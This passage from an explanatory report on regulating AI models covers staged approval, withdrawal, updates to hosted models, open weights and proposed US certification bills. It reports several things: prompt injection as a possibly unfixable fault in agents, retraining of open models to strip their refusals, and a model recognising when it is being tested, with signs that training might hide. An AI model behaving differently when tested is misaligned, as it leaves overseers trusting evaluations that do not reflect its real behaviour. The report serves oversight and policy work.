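Withdrawal worked, but the company couldn't tell which users belonged to the group it had to restrict, so a limit on that group became a shutdown for everyone. Before restricting a model to doctors, adults or residents of one country, an authority should check that the developer can identify them. Otherwise it may have to choose between a limit it can't enforce and a complete shutdown, and a shutdown becomes harder to order as more businesses depend on the model.

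Cutting off customers' access to a model is also easier than stopping one that has escaped its developer's control. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, says no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. The bill would require the largest developers to keep that ability.

#### When one update reaches every user

A developer that hosts its model can fix it for every user at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas after its automated attacker found new weaknesses. Users may therefore be exposed to a known fault for a day instead of months.

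A bad update spreads just as fast. Suppose a million people each send a model ten requests a day, and an update causes 3 failures in every 10,000 requests, the highest rate compatible with the clean trials. If the developer sends the update to everyone, it will cause about 3,000 failures on the first day. If the developer starts with 1 per cent of users, the update will cause about 30, which should be enough to reveal the problem if somebody is checking.

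The update also weakens the evidence behind the approval, because the 10,000 trials tested the previous version. An authority could require the developer to repeat a fixed set of tests before each update and then release the update in stages, with an exception for urgent repairs.

#### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer force updates, monitor use or withdraw the model. It can offer a better version, but anyone can keep the old one and retrain it to remove its refusals. An authority could still forbid companies to use the model, but the ban would not stop attackers, who are the main concern.

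Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers examine it directly, and users don't risk losing it overnight, as Fable's users did. But the methods for deciding how long to carry a known risk assume that exposure ends when the repair is complete, and with public weights it may never end. An authority should therefore judge a fault in such a model as permanent, even if the developer expects to fix it in the next version.

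### Whether a repair will come

David C of the British cyber agency considers it very possible that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated". OpenAI also writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and expects to work on it for years.

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using queries that make the database treat the text purely as data. Current language models have no equivalent safeguard. OpenAI's statement is fairly strong evidence because the company was selling a product with the fault, although it also had a reason to lower users' expectations. Neither statement rules out a future type of model that separates instructions from data.

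Fabricated answers are a more promising target for repair. The makers of TORTUS, a British note-taking tool, found that a safeguard against fabricated content worked well in real consultations. A developer could plausibly promise to reduce fabrication on a defined task by a set date, but not to eliminate it.

There is little basis for setting a repair date for test recognition. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model in November. Training a model not to mention tests could hide those signs without changing the behaviour.

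Nobody would therefore know how to meet a condition such as "fix prompt injection by 30 June". The authority could instead permanently limit what the model can do and set a date for the engineering that enforces the limit. For example, it might require that, by 30 June, software outside the model blocks any payment the user has not confirmed. If a system can't operate safely within such limits, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model.

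### Staged approval as a source of evidence

Some researchers see approval in stages as the only realistic way to learn how AI behaves in use. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, propose "dynamic certification", in which permission grows or shrinks as evidence arrives. They describe how it would work for a delivery robot:

1. Designers write a precise model of what the robot should do, then test it in simulation.
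2. They test the robot in a controlled outdoor area, deliberately creating situations in which it is likely to fail.
3. The robot works on real streets under close monitoring, and the results decide where it may go next.

A drone might similarly start over farmland in daylight and later gain permission to fly at night or over towns.

The main argument for this approach is that an AI system's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and no laboratory can reproduce a city. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, argues similarly that many medical AI devices become unpredictable in ways that appear only after deployment.

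The most serious objection is that a clean record at one stage may be poor evidence of safety at the next. Attackers have little reason to target a model that only summarises web pages. They may start once it can move money, after the authority has approved that stage because the model went a year without incident. Conditional approval also makes the public part of an experiment they did not agree to.

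The authority can partly answer this by requiring hired attackers to test each new power before users get it, as in the robot's second step. It can also collect some evidence from real use without exposing anyone. The FDA's paper suggests shadow deployment, which normally means that a device processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This shows how the device handles real inputs, but not how doctors respond to its answers. Early release is therefore probably the only source of real evidence on some questions about human behaviour.

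Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs better ways of predicting failures and standards written for AI. They warn that without these, it could become a checklist on top of "deploy and monitor", an approach they call a recipe for repeated failures. They also designed the method for machines that move through the physical world. A general-purpose model has no physical area to expand across, so its approval stages would have to be levels of power. European aviation guidance, described by Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2024) in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification*, offers a possible set of levels, from AI that supports a human's decisions, through AI that shares work with a human, to AI that acts without supervision.

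### Approval before release

A stricter option is to ban the release of powerful models until a public body has approved them, as with medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed version, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to show that it met each one. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and which safety measures had to continue.

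Approval requires the developer, which knows the most about the model, to prove its case while it still has a strong commercial reason to cooperate. *Certified Safe* adds that few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to examine. Approval starts before training because someone could steal a finished model, or the developer could use it internally, without any public release.

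*Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, with two deaths between 2010 and 2024, as evidence that the FAA's certification process works. That record is evidence for the wider system of pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as much as for certification. It also excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

By December 2026, American legislators had several proposals to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three in the table below. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the fourth, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the last.

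| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
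| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Release would generally wait until the developer had followed the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly makes approval the normal condition of release. Anthropic's draft is closer to the rules for aircraft already in service, because the government would have to prove a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

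Under the American AI Security Act, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline. This gap matters for schedule pressure because a shortage of reviewers could let a developer proceed without a completed review. American drug law began with a similarly short deadline. The 1938 Act gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

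#### The case against approval

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an approval body could be captured by the companies it regulates or abused for political ends. Its main evidence is the Fable shutdown. A June 2026 executive order had set up voluntary reviews and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, yet the government forced Fable off the market. According to Cato, officials relied on verbal evidence and never published a standard for what made the model dangerous or what would make it safe. Anthropic then negotiated the model's return in private.

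The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also concluded that government approval had become the practice, after officials cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release in July. The agreement between the two organisations makes it more credible that the United States already had informal approval without the safeguards of a formal process.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the Fable case supports clear rules. Cato itself considers an informal system worse in some ways than a formal one, in which an agency must give technical reasons and companies can appeal. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but wants Congress to set up a process with defined limits. The risk of capture remains under any of these laws, but publishing test results and the reasons for decisions would make it easier to detect.

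The technical objection is harder to answer. A drug trial can estimate how often a medicine causes harm because nobody is searching for ways to make the medicine fail, but no test can show that attackers won't find a way to make a model fail. *Certified Safe* itself lists writing a complete set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments for each, among its main challenges. A regulator that required immunity to prompt injection would have to refuse every model that reads outside material and acts on it, while one that didn't would be approving models with a known, unresolved fault. Approval before release would therefore still be conditional, but it would let an outside body set the conditions.

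### Waiting for standards

Others think certification is premature because nobody has agreed on what developers should have to prove about an AI system. The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation on AI for air traffic management, explains why the existing standards for aviation software don't fit AI. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but a trained model has no such code. They also expect a repeated test to give the same result, which may be possible only if the model stops learning. According to the slides, AI suits problems where wrong predictions have minor consequences, and the first version of the FAA's proposed framework covered only uses with little effect on safety.

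That framework also shows how immature the methods were. It scored each element of a risk from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores. A component with nine elements at 1 and one at 10 would average 1.9, so the average could hide a single severe problem. Contissa and colleagues reviewed about a dozen other approaches from regulators, standards bodies and researchers. A certificate based on an unsettled method could do harm by persuading hospitals or airlines that the system has been shown to be safe.

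The best reply is that standards often come from trying to certify real products. The limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours grew out of work on Concorde, and the FAA still writes special conditions when a new design has features its rules don't cover. Waiting also leaves people exposed, as the EU has done by postponing its high-risk AI rules. Even the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

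Special conditions work for aircraft partly because established rules cover the rest of the machine. For a general-purpose model, almost every requirement would have to be a special condition. That is a good reason to withhold a certificate for uses where an error could kill people, but it doesn't justify leaving those uses unrestricted. The FAA avoids both mistakes by beginning with low-risk uses.

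### Which premises hold for which systems

An authority can make up for some missing premises. If no repair is likely, it can make a limit on use permanent, and if users rarely notice failures, it can require checks on a random sample. It can do much less if it can't enforce a limit or withdraw permission, because every other condition depends on one of those powers. The table gives a judgement for a typical product of each kind.

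| System | Triggers understood | Rate and severity bounded | Limits reduce exposure | Failures noticed | Permission can be withdrawn | Repair likely by a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow medical classifier, unchanged between approved updates | Mostly | Yes, for patients like those tested | Yes | Yes, with sample checks | Yes | Often |
| Driverless taxis in one city | Partly | For common crashes, but not yet for deaths | Yes | Partly; regulators rely on company reports | Yes | Often, though the first repair may fail |
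| Note-drafting tool with a clinician's review | Partly | Yes, for fabrications in ordinary use | Partly | Partly; reviewers may stop looking closely | Yes | A lower rate, not zero |
| Hosted chatbot without tools | Partly | Only for defined tasks | Weakly; people ask it anything | Rarely | Yes | A lower rate, not zero |
| Hosted agent that reads outside material and acts on it | No complete list | Severity only, by restricting its tools | Yes, if separate software enforces them | Partly, from logs | Yes | No, for prompt injection |
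| Openly published general-purpose model | No complete list | No | No; users can remove them | Rarely | No | Perhaps, but nobody has to install it |
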